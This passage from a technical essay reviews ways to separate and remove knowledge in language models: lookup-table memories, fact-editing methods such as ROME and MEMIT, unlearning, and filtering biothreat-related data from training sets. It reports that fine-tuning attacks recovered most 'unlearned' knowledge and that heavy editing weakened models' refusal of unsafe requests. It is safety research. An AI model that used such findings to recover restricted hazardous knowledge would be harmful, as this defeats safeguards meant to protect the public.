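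But these results don't show that moving *rare* facts out of a network improves its reasoning. Engram's tables also hold very common phrases, and the gate opens for "by the way" as well as for "Alexander the Great". With the smaller table, Engram gained only 0.2 points on PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects. The reasoning gains may come mostly from handling familiar phrases faster.

Apple's experiments are a more direct test. A 410-million-parameter anchor trained alongside a memory bank scored 55.5 on common-knowledge tests using only its generic block. A model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens without any memory scored 53.2. Pouransari and colleagues think storing rare facts in the memory left the anchor more room for common ones, but they call this preliminary. The generic block also gave the anchor 12% more parameters. Most of the tests involve understanding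 a passage or working out what a pronoun refers to, not solving a problem in several steps.

Cheng and colleagues also switched Engram's tables off in a trained model. It kept 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension, but only 29% to 44% on factual tests. They conclude that the tables are the main store of factual knowledge, which is probably too strong. The model's TriviaQA score fell to 29% of the original, or about 15 if this was the model that scored 50.7. A dense model with only 4.1 billion parameters and no tables scored 33.0, so much of the drop must come from disrupting a network that had never run without its tables. They acknowledge this mismatch between training and testing. In GRAM, core robustness deals with the same problem by training the core both with and without its modules.

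### Later results with lookup tables

Developers have since put lookup tables into much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion elsewhere. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in a similar table.

DeepSeek reports that, before further training as an assistant, V4.1-Flash had about the same world knowledge and reasoning ability as V4-Pro. It has a third as many parameters, or nearly half as many counting its lookup tables. The newer model also had better training data and many other changes, so we can't tell from this comparison how much Engram contributed. DeepSeek says the finished model still trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

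Tests by Qwen's developers cast some doubt on the explanation that the tables help by relieving the early layers. If so, they should help less when placed late in the network. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in a 12-layer model, where the second layer was the best place for a single table. But *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that no depth was consistently best, and that tables at layers 10, 15 and 25 were competitive with early ones.

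One attempt to use a similar memory failed completely. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models that a single researcher trained from scratch. The larger had about 10 billion parameters plus a 1.77-billion-parameter table. During training, the gates closed almost entirely, averaging between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Removing the table from the larger model after training changed its loss by less than 0.001 nats. Vollmer suggests that the table was redundant because the first layers were already combining neighbouring tokens, and that too many phrases shared each row.

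Vollmer's experiment was not a close replication of Engram. Its gate compared the text with a fixed list of numbers instead of with the retrieved entry, so it could not selectively block bad entries. The intended training algorithm also never ran because of a configuration error. The result still shows that adding a memory doesn't guarantee that a network will use it.

### The costs of looking things up

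A failed lookup, like a missed compartment, does less harm if the network has some knowledge to fall back on. Suppose a system finds the right entry for 80% of questions and answers 90% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is 78% if it also answers 30% of the remaining questions correctly, and 72% if it answers none of them. Apple's anchor provides this kind of fallback. Even with blocks that weren't the closest match, its overall performance was at least as good as with no memory.

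Irrelevant entries can also distract a model. Zhao and colleagues found that small models with document retrieval often had trouble using the retrieved text. LMLM can fail by writing a poor request or by accepting the wrong match, since it takes the closest entry above a similarity threshold. Even with such failures counted against it, its perplexity was on average 1.98 lower than the standard model's.

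The delay from a lookup depends on how early the system can determine which data to fetch. Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the computer can fetch the rows while earlier layers are still running. In a test with a 100-billion-parameter table in ordinary computer memory, speed fell by less than 3%. Apple's design chooses its blocks once per answer, which increased the time for a 40-token answer from 1,017 to 1,070 milliseconds. LMLM has to write each request as additional tokens, and a document-retrieval system has to read the documents it retrieves.

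Stored information can also conflict with information in the weights. Suppose a country elects a new president and the developer updates the database. If the network was trained on thousands of mentions of the old name, it may still repeat it. LMLM reduces this risk by not training on returned values. Engram's gate may increase it. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the gate suppresses memory that disagrees with the context. This is useful when a phrase has two meanings, but if earlier layers have already represented the old fact, the gate might suppress a correction too.

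The doctor's question about the barn is harder for some designs than for others. LMLM has to generate an entity and a relation for each lookup, so it can't look up what carries hantavirus until it has generated the name "hantavirus". Engram looks up only phrases that are already in the text. Document retrieval and Apple's topic blocks have a better chance because they search with the whole question, which might closely match a passage about rodent droppings and fever. If the question needs a second fact that depends on the first, the system has to search again after retrieving the first. Zhao and colleagues say questions with several such steps are outside LMLM's current scope and are better suited to documents.

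### Which of these stores are compartments

Under the deletion test, the four designs differ in what an operator can delete and in what would be left.

| Store | What an operator can delete | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Any document | Anything the network learned from the same or similar text |
| LMLM's database | Any fact stored as an entity, a relation and a value | Facts that the marking step missed, and knowledge that doesn't fit this format |
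| Apple's memory bank | The block for a topic | Anything the anchor learned from documents on that topic |
| Engram's tables | The rows that a phrase uses | Anything the rest of the network learned about the subject |

A document store becomes a true compartment if the developer never trains the network on those documents. Zhao and colleagues cite SILO, an earlier system whose developers kept certain sources out of training and supplied them by retrieval. Its perplexity was competitive. LMLM comes closest to this separation for single facts. But deleting every entry about a virus would not remove an explanation of how to culture it, because a laboratory procedure is hard to express as an entity, a relation and a value.

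Apple's blocks at least correspond to topics. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. They present this as a preliminary sign that the design could help with privacy. But the anchor model had trained on all of the documents, and the topics came from automatic clustering. A developer who wanted to restrict virology would therefore have to find every relevant block and then test whether the anchor model could still answer virology questions.

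Engram's tables don't divide knowledge by subject, because their rows correspond to short sequences of tokens and the rest of the network can also learn the same material. Vollmer's models had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows up to 4.3 billion pairs, while each table for pairs had about 1.73 million rows. Most of those pairs never occur, but many phrases still have to share each row, and *TF-Engram* (2026) points out that this prevents the memory from keeping a clean signal for each phrase. Deleting the rows for "viral load" would also damage unrelated phrases, as deleting an article's sinks does in NULLs.

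Improving these tables further may make their entries even less separate. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) found that adding more independent hash tables lowered the loss only modestly. Building the entries for related phrases from shared components, and enlarging those components, lowered the loss more consistently.

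## What knowledge editing shows about where facts are stored

An operator can correct an entry in an external store without changing the network. Researchers have tried to make similar corrections to facts held in an ordinary model's weights through knowledge editing, which means finding the weights responsible for a fact and changing only those. Knowledge editing also tests how separate the facts in an undivided model already are. If it could change any fact without affecting others, ordinary training would already produce something close to compartments.

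Most of this research treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Space Needle, city and Seattle. The two classic methods, ROME and MEMIT, date from 2022, and later methods still build on their formulas.

### Tracing a fact to particular layers

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) first searches for where the model recalls a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt through the model three times.

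1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record the numbers that represent each token at each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back the clean numbers at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that location carries information about the fact.

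The measure for each location is

indirect effect = P(Seattle in the restored run) − P(Seattle in the corrupted run)

If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.10, and restoring one location raises it to 0.40, that location's indirect effect is 0.30.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise lowered the model's probability of giving the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the original activity at a single location, layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers had an effect of 6.6 points there, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to where the model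 uses it. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact in one layer

ROME changes the fact by treating part of a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. Unlike Geva and colleagues, who describe each row of a weight table as a separate memory, ROME treats the whole pattern of activity inside the layer as one key, k. The layer's second table of weights, W, converts each key into a value, v = W × k. Changing the Space Needle's location to Paris takes three steps.

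1. The researchers find the key for "Space Needle" by averaging the layer's activity at the end of the name over 50 short random openings.
2. They search for a value that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that point. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains the same kind of thing.
3. They change W so that the old key gives the new value:

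W′ = W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the target value and the layer's current value. C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it makes the edit act less on patterns that many other subjects use.

The edit also changes other facts whose keys overlap with the key for the Space Needle. Suppose that keys have two numbers, values have one, W is (2, 1), and C makes no difference. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 1), so the layer outputs 2 + 1 = 3, which stands for Seattle. If 5 stands for Paris, the formula changes W to (3, 2), which gives 3 + 2 = 5. A subject with the key (1, −1) is unaffected, because its output was 2 − 1 = 1 and is now 3 − 2 = 1. But the output for a subject with the key (1, 0) rises from 2 to 3.

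For single edits, the overlap did little damage. Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset they built. After the edits, the model nearly always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact instead lowered that figure to 40.4%.

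But the edits worked in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark, which has to be edited separately.

### Editing thousands of facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, changes thousands in one calculation and spreads each change over several layers. The change to each layer's table is

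Δ = R × K₁ᵀ × (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of all the facts to edit, and R holds the gaps between the values the researchers want the layer to give and the values it gives now. C₀ stands for the keys already in use, and making it larger protects old facts but makes the edits less effective.

Suppose an editor wants GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to answer that Michael Jordan plays baseball. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change needed, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

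After 10,000 edits that inserted false facts, GPT-J assigned the new answer a higher probability than the original 98.9% of the time, and 88.6% of the time on rephrased prompts. Its score on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Applying ROME to the same 10,000 facts one after another produced scores of about 50%, which is chance level, on all three measures. ROME's results had begun to decline at 32 edits.

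MEMIT therefore shows that an editor can rewrite many facts in an ordinary model. It gives much weaker support to the idea that each fact has its own place, because all 10,000 edits go into the same six tables and blend with what was already there. An operator can't later switch off a single edit the way they could switch off a module. Meng and colleagues also point out that MEMIT covers only facts with a subject, a relation and an object. It doesn't cover procedures, mathematics or spatial reasoning, and much of what a developer might want to restrict in virology is procedural.

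### Implied facts that fail to change

If a model is edited to include the fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, it should also identify Jack as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark to test them in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They counted only edits that had succeeded on the edited fact, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

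The table gives GPT-2 XL's percentage of correct answers on four of the six tests. The examples assume the model was edited to give the musician Prince a new sibling.

| Test | Example question | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Two steps, starting with the edited fact | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9 | 35.3 |
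| Two steps, ending with the edited fact | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row may be the most surprising, since the correct answers there had not changed. The model gave those answers before the edit, but fewer than 40% of them afterwards. A likely reason is that ROME's key depends only on the subject's name. Every question that begins with "Prince" uses the same key, so changing that key's value affects answers about his mother as well as his siblings.

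In the first three rows, by contrast, a consequence fails to change, perhaps because the model stores it as a separate fact that the edit didn't reach. So the same edits seem to change too many facts about one subject and too few of the facts that follow from the edited one. In both cases, the boundaries between facts inside the model differ from the ones a person would draw.

The poor two-step scores are partly due to models often being unable to combine two separately learned facts when they have to answer immediately, even if nobody has edited them. Still, Cohen and colleagues got better results with a simple alternative that left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, with wording such as "Imagine that ...". On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. Retrieval also supplies new facts through the prompt.

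These results come from old models, and Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's scores rose with model size. Researchers have not settled the problem and are still publishing papers on it, such as *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

### Damage from repeated edits

Keeping a model up to date would mean adding new edits on top of old ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this by making edits to GPT-J one at a time, using 2,000 facts for MEMIT. Accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously with both ROME and MEMIT, and the model also began to lose earlier edits. ROME lost almost three times as many of them as MEMIT.

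*AlphaEdit* (2024) proposed a mathematical guarantee against such damage. The editor collects the keys of a sample of facts to protect, K₀, and allows only changes that have no effect on them:

(W + ΔP) × K₀ = W × K₀

P is a filter that removes from any change, Δ, the part that would alter the output for a protected key. In the Space Needle example, suppose the editor protects the subject with the key (1, 0). Only the second number in W can now change, so W goes from (2, 1) to (2, 3). The output for the Space Needle is still 5, and the output for the protected subject stays at 2. But the output for the subject with the key (1, −1), which ROME left unchanged, falls from 1 to −1 because that subject was not protected. If the editor protects it too, W cannot change. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room for changes to W, but that room is still limited.

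*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated and extended the original experiments, making 2,000 edits from CounterFact to each model in batches of 100. The table shows how often the edited models preferred the new answer, and how they did on similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same.

| Model | New answer preferred, after editing | Similar subjects, before | Similar subjects, after |
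|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 99.3% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 99.8% | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 99.5% | 78.1% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 91.7% | 85.1% | 60.0% |

The edits almost always succeeded, as in the original paper. But the score on similar subjects fell by 8 to 25 points despite the guarantee, which covers only the sampled keys.

On a second dataset, which asks ordinary factual questions, 2,000 edits to Llama 3 left accuracy on unrelated questions at about 32%. This is weak evidence that the edits did little damage. Meng and colleagues warned when they introduced ROME that this test hardly detects damage, because its unrelated questions could be about anything and edits mostly affect related subjects. Removing biology with SGTM likewise did most of its harm to related subjects, medicine and chemistry.

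Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits, testing the models after every thousand. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the limit of the original study, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Heavy editing also lowered the models' scores on general tests of reading and common sense and disrupted their refusal of unsafe requests. By contrast, deleting entries from LMLM's database did not change its performance on anything else.

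Suresh and Hariharan could not explain one difference between their results and the original paper's. The original paper gave Llama 3 a score of 32.4 for whether longer passages agreed with the new facts, but they measured 3.4, about the same as before editing. They could not find the cause in the published code, and they don't claim that it is an error.

CounterFact is a harsh test because every edit contradicts the model's training data. Correcting outdated facts might do less damage. Even so, a few thousand edits is a small number for a model that people expect to answer questions about most of the world.

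### Where a fact is and where an edit works

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues had shown that, averaged over many facts, edits worked best in about the same middle layers that tracing identified. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this held for individual facts. If tracing places one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, each should be easiest to edit in the layer where tracing placed it.

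They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited each at nine different layers. They scored every edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) ÷ (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

Tracing was almost useless for predicting these scores. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to sit in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still changed them.

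These percentages make the result look a little stronger than it is, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left 41.5% for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

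To explain this, they suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. This fits the earlier conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable.

This also means that a successful edit is poor evidence that the old fact was deleted. If layer 6 now adds a strong signal for "Paris", the operator sees the right answer, but the signal for "Seattle" may still be in the weights of layer 17. Hase and colleagues caution that they used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, and that other ways of locating facts might work better.

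### Different weights for different questions

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) suggests why it is so hard to trace a fact to a single location. The researchers examined whether a model uses the same weights for a fact however someone asks about it. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France can use the fact to complete a sentence, choose the right answer from four options or confirm that a statement is true. If a model stored the fact only once, learning to give the answer in one format should let it answer in every other format it has mastered.

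Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, using six question formats. In 1,031 cases, the model could already give a fact in one format and could generally answer questions in another. In 47.9% of these cases, it still couldn't give the fact in the second format. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%, so the larger model did no better.

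Part of this may be because some formats require more knowledge than others, as recognising Paris among four cities takes less knowledge than naming it. When a model first learned a fact in a format that only required choosing an answer, the fact rarely carried over to formats that required producing one. Facts first learned by producing the answer carried over to choosing it more often, though still far from always.

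The researchers therefore also looked at the weights. For each combination of fact and format, they searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons that the model needed only for that combination. In one experiment, on the official languages of countries, switching off such a set lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. Results were similar in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

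A search for sets of weights with narrow effects may find some even in a network that shares many weights across facts. Two checks by Elhelo and colleagues reduce this concern. They tested the sets on wordings they had not used in the search. They also hid the subject from the model and then restored only the activity of the chosen components, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. They acknowledge that other sets of weights might support the same fact, and that they tested only simple, well-known facts.

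Written reasoning made the separation less effective. In a test about which country a landmark is in, switching off the weights for a format reduced the accuracy of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, by 20% to 72% when it had to answer directly and by 12% to 30% when it could reason first. Switching off the weights for other formats reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned than when it answered directly, so the reasoning probably drew on several versions of the fact. If an editor removes a fact from a model's direct answers, the model may therefore still reach it by reasoning.

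This study suggests that a model built without compartments is more divided than most people would expect, but in a way that is useless to an operator who wants to delete a fact. The operator needs each fact to be stored separately from other facts, but training seems to have produced something closer to a separate store for each way of asking about a fact.

### Why unlearning often hides knowledge

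Unlearning is a larger version of the same problem, in which the developer wants to remove a whole body of text or a subject. The ideal result is a model retrained without that material, which is usually too expensive. A common shortcut continues training with the goal partly reversed:

objective = −(loss on the text to forget) + λ × (loss on other text)

Lowering this objective makes the model worse at the first text while keeping it good at the second, and λ sets the balance. But the first term has no lower limit, and Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, note that training on it alone eventually wrecks the model's ability to write coherently. Even with the second term, the method changes weights that other subjects rely on, and the sample of other text can't represent everything worth keeping.

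The training objective also measures only the model's outputs, so training can lower it by blocking access to a piece of knowledge without removing it, just as an edit in one layer can override a fact stored in another.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts or only blocks access to them. They fine-tuned a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, as an attacker who knew those facts might, and then tested it on other forgotten facts that could not be guessed from the first group. The fine-tuning could not have taught the model these other facts, so any that came back must still have been in the weights after unlearning. The attack recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. A model that once answered 80% of the questions correctly would return to about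 70%.

Later methods have mostly faced the same trade-off. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods, divides the field into two families. Methods that change the weights risk severe damage to general ability. Methods that intervene while the model is running preserve it but may leave the knowledge in the model.

Prenkaj and colleagues' own method belongs to the second family. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small networks that turn down selected neurons when a prompt concerns the forgotten subject. On a test that tries to draw out the knowledge with adversarial questions, it scored 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the best rival (lower is better). Anyone with access to the weights could delete the added networks and recover the original model, so their conclusion that the knowledge is gone goes too far. The method may still be good enough for a company that runs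 the model on its own computers.

### Whether hard-to-edit models count against compartments

Critics of compartments might argue that if ordinary training mixes facts so thoroughly, perhaps the mixing makes models good, and a design that prevents it must make them worse.

Failed edits to undivided models don't show that dividing knowledge would reduce performance. Ordinary training doesn't reward keeping subjects apart, so a network would mix them even if separating them would barely reduce its performance. Howe and Wingate's experiments also showed that training doesn't always find the best arrangement. Editing experiments also change a model after it has been trained, whereas GRAM and NULLs sort knowledge as the model learns it, so the rest of the network can adapt to the division. How much performance these methods lose has to be measured directly.

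The findings of Elhelo and colleagues weaken one assumption in the critics' argument, that an undivided network learns shared material once and uses it everywhere. If a model needs partly separate weights to state a fact and to recognise it, it probably uses some of its capacity to store duplicates. Elhelo and colleagues mention this possible waste but did not measure it.

Developers who expect to remove or update knowledge have a reason to plan for it during training, because it is difficult to do afterwards. The experiments by Wybitul and colleagues support this, since unlearning biology usually did much less damage to other subjects in models whose training had kept biology more separate. Some editing researchers have reached a similar solution for models that are already trained. Meng and colleagues describe SERAC, an editing system that leaves the original weights unchanged and sends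 questions about edited facts through a separate set of parameters.

Compartments would not solve every problem that editing has exposed. If an operator changes a footballer's club in a database from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the entry for his country of residence stays the same. Retraining a whole module on recent text is more likely to update both facts, because articles about the transfer will probably also mention his move to the United States.

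## What is lost when a compartment is closed

A developer who uses compartments to restrict knowledge would keep some of them closed for most users most of the time. Even if the complete system performs as well as an undivided one, those users would rarely have access to it. How much they lose depends on how often they need knowledge from a closed compartment, including for questions that appear to be about another subject.

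### Questions that draw on several subjects

An ability is entangled with a body of knowledge if it depends on that knowledge, even though most people would assign the two to different subjects. Suppose a public-health student asks how to design and test a better flu vaccine. Answering requires immunology to explain what the vaccine should do in the body, virology to explain how flu changes and how many people catch it each winter, and statistics to calculate how many volunteers the trial needs.

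With virology closed, the model can still do the statistics, but it may start from the wrong infection rate. If 10% of unvaccinated people catch flu in a season and the vaccine halves their risk, a standard calculation gives about 430 volunteers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If only 2% catch it, the trial needs about 2,300 in each group. A model that guessed 10% when the truth was 2% would do every step of the statistics correctly and still recommend a trial less than a fifth of the right size.

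A statistics exam would not reveal this problem, because its questions include the numbers. Most benchmarks also test one subject at a time. Letting the shared core learn harmless facts such as infection rates would help, if the developer could separate them from the rest of virology.

### Language models trained without hazardous biology

Data filtering is the closest large-scale evidence on closed compartments, because a filtered model lacks the removed knowledge altogether. The comparison makes filtering look slightly less harmful than it is, because a filtered model is usually trained on extra text about other subjects.

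In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The main stage used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the last stage used 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and worked questions. They filtered this data in two ways to remove knowledge related to biological threats. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the last. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the last stage it dropped those documents only if a trained classifier also flagged them, which removed 4.96%.

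The researchers measured the target knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original exam, so they made two versions that are harder to answer with such shortcuts. One drops questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For the other, the researchers show the model each option separately and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

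| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target knowledge, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Target knowledge, options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

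Filtering lowered the target scores to about chance in one format and by 8 or 9 points in the other. General scores hardly changed, apart from a 7-point gain on LAMBADA with the weak filter. Removing biology is unlikely to make a model better at finishing stories, so the gain probably comes from the replacement documents or from chance differences between training runs. The strong filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU could have similar causes.

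The choice of neighbouring subjects matters more for users. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology as harmless knowledge worth keeping, but left out MMLU's questions on virology and medical genetics because they overlap with what the filter was meant to remove. That makes sense for judging whether the filter worked, but a virology student is among the people with most to lose, and by these measures the student's loss either counts as a success or isn't counted. Their main test of unrelated knowledge averages the other 53 MMLU subjects, which range from anatomy and clinical medicine to law and philosophy, so a sizeable drop in medicine alone would barely change the average.

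In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect on the targeted knowledge. They used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold, topped the data up to its original size, and trained a model on it. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% without filtering to 30.8% with it. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points.

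Chen and colleagues used chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to test the harmless subjects closest to the target knowledge. At their chosen threshold, scores on those questions did not drop significantly, and neither did scores on prose, code, mathematics or MMLU as a whole. When they made the filter too aggressive, chemistry and biology scores fell most. The result at the chosen threshold is only mildly reassuring, because a filter that removes little of the target knowledge should also do little damage to related knowledge.

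### Protein models trained without viruses

Protein models allow a cleaner test because databases already record which proteins come from viruses. These models process chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as a language model processes words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, compared models trained with and without viral proteins in their data. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 315 billion tokens.

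At every model size, filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats. On viral proteins, the widest filter raised the loss of the 650-million-parameter model by 0.161 nats. The researchers also compared the models' rankings of mutations with rankings from laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements and left it almost unchanged across 186 non-viral sets. When the models predicted which parts of a folded protein touch, filtering lowered precision by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points on the others.

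The damage was very uneven across the targeted viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the 3-billion-parameter model's extra loss on the viral families with enough test proteins. The correlation for mutations fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins best, so their performance had the most room to fall there. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model still performed about as well on the rest. In the earlier accounting, S is small here and U is large.

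Larger models lost more from filtering, as they did in the experiments with GRAM. From the smallest to the largest size, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, and the filtered model's by only 0.071. Both gained about 0.23 on non-viral mutations. If this pattern continues, users will notice the difference between an open and a closed compartment more as models improve, even if other subjects are unaffected.

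Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and their design is relatively weak on viral proteins. Their non-viral score is an average over proteins of all kinds, so it could hide worse performance on the few that closely resemble viral ones. Text is probably harder to divide than proteins, because a single review article on flu vaccines can cover virology, immunology and trial design, whereas a protein either comes from a virus or doesn't.

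### Classifier errors at the boundary

For text, a developer has to decide where virology ends and then find the documents on the wrong side. Two numbers describe how well a classifier does this:

precision = relevant documents flagged ÷ all documents flagged

recall = relevant documents flagged ÷ all relevant documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested their list of terms on 30,330 labelled documents, of which 10,809 were relevant. Its recall was 98.21% and its precision was 44.02%, which gives these totals:

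- relevant documents flagged: 0.9821 × 10,809 ≈ 10,616
- all documents flagged: 10,616 ÷ 0.4402 ≈ 24,116
- harmless documents flagged: 24,116 − 10,616 = 13,500

Harmless documents therefore made up 56% of what the list flagged.

The share of harmless documents was probably higher among the 8.42% of web documents that the strong filter removed than in the test set. More than a third of the test documents were relevant, and many of the others were general biology papers, whereas relevant documents are much rarer on the web. In another version of the filter, the trained classifier checked the flagged web documents and removed only those it scored above 0.5. This removed 0.94% of all documents, so if the classifier was roughly right, nearly 90% of the web documents that the strong filter removed were harmless.

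These mistakes mostly affect neighbouring subjects. The list flagged 69% of the harmless documents in the biology-heavy test set. Its terms include "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies", and any two of them are enough to remove an article. The student with the vaccine question would therefore lose some immunology as well as virology, although nobody meant to restrict immunology.

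Finer labels reduce this damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data and tried to keep biology. They labelled single tokens, so an article about hydroponic farming could lose a phrase about food poisoning and keep the rest. In models with 521 million parameters, trained with 3% to 50% of the text removed, filtering tokens damaged biology less than filtering whole documents did for the same loss of medical ability. At 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology exams and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. The damage seems to drop quickly as subjects become less related to the one removed, as it did with SGTM.

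A classifier that scores well on a test can still be a poor filter. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on artificial documents. The most accurate one needed too much compute to run on all the training text, so they used it to double-check documents that a less demanding classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered text had slightly more knowledge of the harmful material than one trained with no filter. The researchers suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

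Wrongly flagging harmless text does less harm with compartments than with filtering. If a filter wrongly removes an article on vaccine trials from the training data, every user loses what the model would have learned from it. In a modular system, the article goes into the virology module, so users with access still benefit. These errors therefore harm only users without access, though in most services they would be the majority.

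### How a model responds without the knowledge

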